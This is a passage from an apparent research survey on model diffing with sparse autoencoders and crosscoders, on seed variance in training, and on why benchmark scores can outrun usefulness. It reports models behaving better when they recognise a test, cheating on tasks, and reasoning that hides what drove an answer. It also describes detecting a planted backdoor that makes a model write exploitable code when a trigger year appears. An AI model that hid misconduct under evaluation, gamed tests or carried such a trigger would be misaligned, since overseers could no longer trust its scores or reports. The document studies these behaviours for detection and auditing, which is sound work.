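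One solution, used by Du and colleagues and by Chopra, is to apply a single SAE to every version of the model. Another is to continue training the original model's SAE on the new model, so that each feature keeps its place in the list but its direction can change. Barez and colleagues describe a version that also separates the effects of the new model and the new data. Researchers retrain the SAE with only the data changed, then with only the model changed, and finally with both changed. Features that appear only in the last case probably come from fine-tuning. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), this approach shows changes in individual features that a shared dictionary would average away, but it requires the two models to have the same architecture.

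### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, with its shared dictionary for two models, at Anthropic. It computes a single list of feature strengths from both models' activations for the same token. A feature's output weights for each model form a decoder vector, which helps to rebuild that model's activations. Training minimises

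loss = squared error for model A + squared error for model B + sum over features of strength × (length of A's vector + length of B's vector)

The length of a vector is also called its norm. If a feature helps to rebuild only model B's activations, its vector for A is wasted, and the penalty shrinks it. Researchers can therefore classify a feature by B's share of the total length:

share = length of B's vector / (length of A's vector + length of B's vector)

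A share near 0.5 means the feature is common to A and B, while a share near 0 or 1 means it is specific to A or B. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to several models at once.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a dictionary of a million features. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Only four to five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

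A shared feature can still have changed. For a few thousand shared features, the two vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The vectors' relative lengths don't show this, so *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also records the angle between them.

### Shared features that look new

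Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look as though training had created it. This can happen in two ways, which simple numbers illustrate:

- **Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept adds 3 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, the feature has a strength of 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. A base vector of length 0.4 would remove a squared error of 0.16 but add a penalty of 0.4. Any shorter vector would also cost more than it saved, so training shrinks the base vector to zero. The feature now looks specific to the chat model, although both models contain the concept.
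- **Latent decoupling.** One shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model adds a penalty of 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together add 1 each, which is also 2. The crosscoder has no reason to prefer the shared feature, so it may learn the pair instead.

Latent scaling is a check for finding the false cases. It finds the number by which a feature's chat vector should be multiplied to best explain the base model's activations, finds the corresponding number for the chat model, and divides the first by the second. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. On the small model Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed a stricter version of this check.

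They corrected this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a vector, so it does not force a small base vector to zero. It also favours a shared feature over a duplicated pair, which would take up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the check. They included features for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

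Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features explain why the two models behave differently. They added the features to the base model's activations, fed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They split the features with the highest chat shares into a higher and a lower half. Near the start of a reply, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the lower half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by chat share did not help identify which ones closed more of the gap.

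The corrected method can narrow down what changed, but it can't show whether a chat-specific feature represents a concept learned during fine-tuning or an old one that has become active in new contexts.

### Working with the differences directly

Both kinds of crosscoder use most of their capacity for what the models have in common, because a shared feature reduces two errors at once. The same team tried a simpler method in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. For each token, they subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an SAE on the result. This difference SAE closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from a bigger dictionary.

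The part of the difference that the crosscoder did not reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so supplying either half of a small difference would close about three quarters of the gap. A researcher who looked only at the crosscoder's features would have missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

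Subtracting one model's activations from another's loses some information. A difference of 2 could mean that a feature rose from 0 to 2 or from 5 to 7, and only the first looks like a new feature. The method also needs two models whose activations line up number by number, so it suits checkpoints of one model better than unrelated models.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the method on a model with 360 million weights and a planted flaw. The model wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code that was open to attack when the prompt gave 2024. The best feature from the difference SAE detected 25% of the prompts with the 2024 trigger and raised no false alarms, while the best feature from an L1 crosscoder detected less than 1%.

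The 25% was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. But Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature, whereas an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to notice that feature among thousands of others. The crosscoder also used the penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be faulty, so the result is weak evidence about newer crosscoders.

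### Narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on a single small subject. It can change behaviour a lot while changing few features, and those features contribute so little to the reconstruction error that a crosscoder tends to ignore them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, dealt with this by adding a term to the loss:

extra loss = squared error in predicting (new model's activations − base model's activations)

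The crosscoder may use only its non-shared features for this prediction. Its training text also includes each model's replies to general prompts, since the replies are likely to show what fine-tuning changed.

The team tested the method on ten models that researchers had given unusual traits, such as a false belief about baking, a habit of giving dangerous advice, or a love of cats. The method found a relevant feature in all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. A feature counted as relevant only if its strongest examples matched the trait and steering with it affected the trait, which leaves room for judgement. In the cat-loving model, for example, steering had only weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

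When the team compared two identical copies of a model, every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. This test is easy to pass, though, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text.

An even simpler method can often reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran base models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference indicated its subject.

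The team read the difference in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt designed to make the model name the word that an activation represents. They also amplified it and added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a clean joke, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. A second agent saw only ordinary replies, but could put more questions to the models:

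| | Identified the broad subject or behaviour | Gave a detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking in every context. To test this, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

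If this explanation is right, more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. When the team added 40,000 web texts, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the broad subject. The added texts also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, most noticeably a Llama model with one billion weights.

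Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method could therefore detect careless fine-tuning on one subject, but a developer could hide the subject, perhaps unintentionally, by mixing in ordinary data. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models in its tests, but those models had undergone the same kinds of narrow training, so it may not do as well on ordinary post-training either.

### Comparing different architectures

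A new model often has a different architecture from the one it replaces, which rules out subtracting one model's activations from the other's. Crosscoders can still compare the two because they use separate vectors for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserved one section of the dictionary for each model and a third section for shared features. Features in a model's reserved section can't help to rebuild the other model's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared features.

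Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the result as a tool for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They found several features that acted as controls for specific behaviours:

- In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, one feature controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and amplifying it produced propaganda.
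- In Llama, amplifying one feature turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Political features were expected from earlier work, but the copyright feature was a surprise, so it is better evidence that the tool can find unknown differences.

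They also checked whether each feature was absent from the other model. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate the feature. Then they steered each model with its own version of the feature and had a Claude model rate how similar the effects were. All the main features got the top score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated version did not reproduce the effect. So Llama has no simple equivalent of Qwen's feature, though it may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

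Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any important difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the tool only for a first screening. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, though some narrower political features did not. The tool also can't show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately.

A more serious problem for studying the effects of training is that the method struggled in early trials comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Shportko and colleagues used the same design to make such a comparison for tool use. Strengthening 38 shared features raised correct tool calls by 62.5 points, almost as much as strengthening the single reserved feature. Much of what the model needed to call tools was therefore also available in the features labelled as common to both models.

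### From correlation to cause

All these methods identify features that might cause a model's new behaviour. A feature that is stronger after training may cause that behaviour or only occur alongside it, so researchers test it by changing the feature and observing what the model does.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

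Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along that direction. For a direction of length 1, the formula is

new activations = old activations − (old activations · direction) × direction

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, as a linear probe does. In the earlier example, the probe's direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the activations (2, 1) scored 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.8, −0.6), which the probe scores at zero. If the model then gets worse at a task, it was probably relying on something along that direction.

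Barez and colleagues caution that if ablating a direction does not change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the information, because it may have another copy elsewhere. Ablation can also remove other concepts that partly share the direction. Activation patching copies the component along a direction from one input's activations into another's, to test whether that component is enough to produce the behaviour.

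To find out why a model behaves as it does, an auditor needs to suppress features (ablation) as well as amplify them (steering). Amplifying Llama's American exceptionalism feature changed its answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can therefore produce the behaviour, but there is no evidence that Llama's normal answers depend on it.

Strong steering can push activations to values that the model would never produce itself, so steering experiments need a good control. Random directions are a common choice, but the model may barely respond to them, which makes almost any real feature look important by comparison. When testing the traces of narrow fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between two of the model's own activations, taken from random positions in chat text. These differences had almost no effect in two of the three models, so the much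 larger effect of the trace did not come just from disturbing the model.

Steering the base model can also help show whether fine-tuning created a new mechanism or activated an existing one. Kassem and colleagues asked a base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and it correctly said they don't. When they added the direction found in the fine-tuned model, the base model endorsed the false claim. Its later layers could therefore already produce the behaviour from that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made the direction active. However, the experiment doesn't show that the base model ever activates this direction without steering.

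### Evidence from what the model writes

Researchers can also compare models without access to their activations. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model reads many pairs of replies from two models to the same prompts and proposes how the models differ. The method matched one based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour. It can find only differences that appear in the replies, so it would probably miss a behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

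Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and anyone can read it. If a later checkpoint starts to mention what the grader rewards, researchers have good reason to investigate. But written reasoning may not report what drives an answer. Training often scores only the final answer, so a model can earn the same reward whether or not its reasoning accurately describes how it reached that answer. The model may leave out something that influenced it, or write a plausible argument for an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers can test the reasoning by altering or deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes, much as Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about the grader.

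## When is a detected difference real?

Most studies of what training changes compare one base model with one trained model. But training depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Repeating the same training with a different seed produces a different model, so some of the changes a study finds might not appear in a second run.

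The random seed can substantially affect both a model's score and its internal circuits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved a fine-tuned model's benchmark score about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), six small models pretrained with different seeds relied on different attention heads for the same task. Removing those heads nearly eliminated the measured accuracy, while removing random heads had almost no effect, so the circuits were real even though the training recipe alone did not determine which heads formed them.

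### Comparing training with its own reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how far training moves a model and how far apart reruns of the same training end up. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to call software functions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO, and they ran each recipe several times. They then built a co-activation graph for each model, which records the features that tend to be active together:

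1. Run the model on 500 passages of general text and save the activations at the last token, in one earlier layer and one later layer.
2. Convert the activations into features, using the same two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every model. Both come from the base model.
3. For each passage, multiply the strength of every active feature in the earlier layer by the strength of every active feature in the later layer. Keep the 2,000 largest products and average them over the passages.
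4. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. Each pair is an edge of the graph.

The distance between two graphs is

distance = 1 − (edges in both graphs / edges in at least one graph)

If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 edges, the two graphs share 9,700 edges and contain 10,300 between them, so the distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058.

Chen and colleagues counted a run as clearly different from the base model only if it was further from the base than any two reruns were from each other:

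| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changed the graph, but the distance between two SFT runs was still more than half their distance from the base model. The result held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, where reruns were 0.022 to 0.026 apart and 0.044 to 0.045 from the base model.

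DPO's results were at the edge of its rerun range. Three of four runs fell outside the range after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60, while the average distance from the base hardly changed. The team withdrew an earlier claim that the effect grew with training. That claim rested on counts of zero, two and four, but the team had built some of the graphs on different types of GPU. Rebuilding the base model's graph on another type moved it by 0.037, about as far as a rerun did, and the pattern disappeared when they built every graph on the same type.

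### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose training changes the graph no more than rerunning it does. The base model then behaves like one more run, and any of the models is equally likely to be the odd one out. Statisticians call such models exchangeable. With k runs and one base model, the probability that every run is further from the base than any two runs are from each other is at most

p = 1/(k + 1)

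With four runs, the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2, however far away the base is. Reaching the customary threshold of 0.05 takes 19 runs, all of them outside the range. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the range, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Twenty runs form 190 pairs, but each run appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. For the same reason, the size of the SFT effect does not justify reporting a tiny probability. The distance between the original SFT run and the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. That is a good reason to think the effect is large, but with four reruns the guaranteed bound on that probability is still 0.2.

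The bound also assumes that the base model and the trained runs are exchangeable, which Chen and colleagues present as a modelling choice. This assumption is not literally true, because every run starts from the base model, so the base is not another draw from the same process.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of complete separation in either direction would be 2/70, or about 0.03, because only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them completely. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the SFT recipe also used different data and a learning rate ten times higher.

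Developers rarely release repeated training runs of public models. For Tülu 3, Chen and colleagues found one checkpoint each for SFT and DPO, and two RL models trained from the same DPO model. SFT changed the graph by 0.33, and DPO changed it by a further 0.20. The two RL runs changed it by 0.04 and 0.09, and the resulting graphs differed from each other by 0.10. This suggests that SFT and DPO caused most of the change, but two runs can give a bound of 1/3 at best, and the two RL runs also used different algorithms.

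### Why a non-detection is not proof of no change

GRPO must have changed something in Qwen3-1.7B, because the model's accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%. But the graph showed no change that stood out from the variation between reruns.

A rerun comparison can miss a change that happens in every run. Suppose every run adds or drops the same 90 edges in the graph, and each run also changes 90 other edges that no other run changes. Each run then differs from the base by 180 edges. Any two runs also differ by 180, since the shared changes cancel out. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the base from another rerun, although half of each run's changes were systematic.

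By this arithmetic, the measured distances imply that two SFT runs share about 70% of their changes, while two DPO or GRPO runs share about half. Two runs would also appear to share half their changes if the base were just another run, so these distances can't show whether GRPO made a consistent change that differences between reruns obscured.

The choice of text could also hide a change. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on function calls but built the graphs from general text. When they rebuilt the graphs from function-calling prompts, the GRPO runs differed so much from one another that even SFT's change fell within their range. A test that can't detect SFT's change gives no useful information about a smaller one. To show that GRPO left the model's internals almost unchanged, Chen and colleagues would have needed to decide in advance how small a change counts as negligible and then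 show that the real change was smaller, which they did not do.

### Signatures that were there before training

Some apparent effects of training are properties of the base model. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active later-layer features received 42.9% of the total edge weight, compared with 42.7% in the base model's graph. Randomly reassigning the GRPO model's weights among its edges gives about 33%, so the concentration is far too strong to be chance. A researcher who had only the GRPO model might therefore wrongly conclude that RL concentrates computation in a few features.

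The measuring tool can also create a pattern. Researchers often count active features to see whether training makes a model use fewer of them. The SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B always keep 50 features active, so the count was 50 for every version of the model.

In this comparison, whether concentration grows with model size depends on which features are counted. An earlier draft of the same study reported that it does, because the share held by the top 1% of the whole dictionary was 71% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and 84% in the 8-billion-weight model. But the larger model's dictionary was twice as big, so its top 1% contained 655 features instead of 328. When only active features are counted, the share falls from 42.7% in the smaller model to 35.2% in the larger one.

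### SAEs find different features each time

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, then matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only 30%. With 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

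A feature with a convincing description may not reappear in a second sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1). The closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. GPT-2 is a small model and each dictionary had only 16,000 features, which probably explains part of the higher overlap, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

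The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them hardly affected how well the SAE rebuilt GPT-2's activations, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE. Two SAEs can cover the same region with features that don't match. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular directions lies in the same three-dimensional space as they do, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, too low to count as a match.

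Even when researchers use one SAE for every checkpoint, as Chen and colleagues did, the features they find may depend on that SAE's random seed. It is therefore safer to claim that training affected a region of the activations than to claim that it created a particular feature.

### What a random control can reveal

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for studying neural networks can fail in a similar way. In one demonstration, a simple probe could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights, so probe results from a trained model need to be compared with results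 from a random one.

SAEs need this kind of check too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their starting values. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90), and slightly better on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation. Good scores on the standard tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

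Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with random directions in place of the trained SAE's features, and SFT differed just as clearly from the range of the GRPO runs. The change in the activations was therefore not an artefact of the trained dictionary, but detecting it does not show whether the dictionary's features are meaningful. The team tried only one random set of directions.

### A different graph can carry out the same computation

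Even a reproducible difference in structure may not change the procedure a model carries out. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for circuits and found 464 distinct edges in total, but only seven of them appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether differences between extracted circuits reflect distinct procedures. The researchers extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did find a difference in small networks that the team had trained to use two separate rules, so the method can detect distinct procedures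 when they exist.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a causal test on their SFT result, with the analysis fixed in advance. They replaced the contributions of the earlier-layer features behind the edges found only in the SFT graph with values from a different passage. Over 4,816 new passages, this changed the SFT model's predictions 12 times as much on average as doing the same to random features of similar frequency (3.5 times, comparing medians). The features clearly affect the SFT model's output, but they might have affected the base model's output just as much.

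To find out whether SFT had given them a larger role, the team did the same with the features behind the edges that only the base graph contained, and calculated

gain in role = (effect of SFT-only features − effect of base-only features, in the SFT model) − (the same difference in the base model)

A positive result would mean that the SFT-only features had become relatively more important. The result was −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000, so these features had become slightly less important. With 2,000 edges, the base-only features had less effect than random ones, so the comparison could not be interpreted. The researchers concluded that SFT had changed the structure of the graph, but they did not claim that it had changed the mechanism.

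A test of the missing edges supports this caution. Of the edges found in the base model and every GRPO run, 138 were missing in the SFT model, and 86 of those led to a single feature for numbers, spaces and markup. If SFT had cut these connections, removing the features that feed into that feature should have had less effect on it in the SFT model than in the base model. Instead, removing them raised the feature's activation by 5.7% in the SFT model and 4.9% in the base model.

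### A standard of evidence

A claim that training changed a model's internal procedure needs four kinds of evidence, because each one rules out a different mistake:

| Evidence | Mistake it guards against | Findings that often lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model | Crediting training with something that was already there | Statistics from a single trained model |
| Reruns of the same training | Crediting the method with the effects of one seed | Most comparisons of a base model with a trained one |
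| Random control | Accepting a result that the tool would give for almost anything | Probe accuracies and descriptions of features |
| Intervention | Treating a change in structure as a change in procedure | Counts of changed edges or features |

Reruns are the check that studies most often omit. Chen and colleagues know of no other recent study of RL's internal effects that compares its findings with the variation between runs. For example, Shi and colleagues compared their SFT and RL models with the base model and intervened on features, but did not test whether the differences were larger than those caused by changing the random seed. They found that SFT disrupts a model more than RL does, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the same using different methods. This agreement makes it more credible that SFT is more disruptive, but neither study shows how much of the gap would remain if the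 models were retrained.

Comparing two identical copies of a model, as Kassem and colleagues did, can't replace repeating the fine-tuning. Identical copies lack the variation between training runs, so the comparison can't show how many of the features found after fine-tuning would reappear in a second run.

Comparing one base model with one trained model is still useful for deciding where to look. An intervention can then show that a feature affects that trained model, which may be all that someone auditing it needs. Repeated training runs are essential for claims about what SFT or RL does in general.

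## Why can a score rise more than usefulness at work?

Training can change a model in real, repeatable ways and raise its score without making it much more useful to the people who deploy it. The model may have seen the test problems during training, or the test may be faulty. The model may rely on a shortcut that works only in the setting where its developers trained and tested it. It may present its answers better without improving their content, or behave better when it recognises a test.

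### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Zhang and colleagues scored the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bugs that was for a time the standard test of coding ability. Each problem pairs a real bug report from an open-source project with tests for the fix. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500.

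In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and contamination (models had seen the problems or their solutions in training).

To check the tests, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

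- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on one way of writing the fix. In one case they looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the fault report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests covered things that the description left out. One description explained a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
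- The remaining seven had assorted faults.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set. A model that failed them and solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. That is a large number, since the best score had risen by only six points, or 30 problems, in the previous six months. In one of the 31, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included this setting and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

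OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the fix with the exact line numbers. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

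Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A faulty test fails a model that works out its own correct fix, but may pass one that remembers the original fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore reflect more exposure to the answers. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *SWE-bench Verified*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also rates the older benchmark of the same name as flawed.

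### Shortcuts that work in one setting

A sound test that is entirely new to the model can still mislead if it shares a quirk with the training data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. Networks could also identify an X-ray's institution almost perfectly, so the institution was a strong clue to whether the X-ray showed pneumonia.

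The researchers measured how often the network ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above all the others, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.86 on the first test.

Models with equal scores can still perform differently in use. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Networks trained to examine photographs of the eye showed the same pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from their training data. A developer who used the standard test to choose among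 these networks would have been choosing at random, because their scores on it were so similar.

Language models with the same total score can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models based on Llama 3 that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a broad reasoning benchmark, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. The study used results from 1,348 models to fit a statistical map of which models succeed on which questions. Part of a model's score depended on which answer was correct, as it would if the model favoured "yes" or option A. Removing that part changed the models' ranking.

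### Better answers or better presentation?

Some rankings have no answer key and rely on people's preferences. On the website LMArena, visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of the votes of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, studied a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it that had risen in these ratings after training with SimPO, a preference method related to DPO. It led the original by 20 points, so it would expect to win about 53% of votes between the two. LMArena also publishes ratings that adjust for style, such as the length and formatting of answers:

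| | SimPO version's lead | Lead after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10 | −12 |

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the improvement may be largely superficial. That fits the results in coding and mathematics, where most or all of the lead disappears, but three quarters of the overall lead remains. The differences are small, and the published table gives no margins of error.

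The team then used crosscoders to look for what had changed inside the model. They found no features specific to either version when they compared the two directly, so they compared each with the pretrained model they both came from. This revealed 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and sorted the features into categories.

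The changes they report sound dramatic, including a 151.7% rise in instruction-following and a 68.5% fall in the detection of hallucinations (invented facts). But these are changes in each category's share of the features. The shares match totals of 112 and 89 sorted features, which gives these counts:

| Category | Reported change | Features in the original | Features in the SimPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
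| Instruction-following | +151.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Language skills | +43.8% | 7 | 8 |
| Safety | +32.8% | 18 | 19 |
| Information processing | +6.0% | 19 | 16 |
| Hallucination detection | −68.5% | 4 | 1 |

Information processing's share rose even though its count fell, because the total fell faster. Separately trained crosscoders can learn different features, so a second pair might easily change counts of four and one to two and three. The team did not steer or ablate the features, and they accept that their analysis can't show that the features caused the change in ratings. Such a result is most useful for suggesting what to test next. For example, a developer who saw the last row of the table could ask both versions of the model about people and events that don't exist, and count the invented answers.

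### When a model recognises the test

A test also overstates progress if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In peralice's quick experiment, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 23 points lower than Fable 5.1's on an unlabelled task, but 46 points lower when the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark. A developer who ran only the labelled test would have reported twice the improvement that users would see on unlabelled work.

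This need not involve reward-seeking, since a model could learn to be careful around anything that looks like an exam without representing a grader. The practical problem is the same either way, and removing the label may not solve it. A model may also recognise a test because the task looks artificial, and then even the cheating rate measured without the label would underestimate cheating in real use.

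### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A project's maintainers, the people who approve changes to it, may reject code that passes every test if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether maintainers would merge a model's work. Their benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes coding agents. Maintainers write a list of requirements for each task, and graders use it alongside hidden tests.

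Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, with larger tasks, stricter requirements and more kinds of work. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and any other solution earns marks for the requirements it meets. A score of 45% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes. These are the results for models that took both versions:

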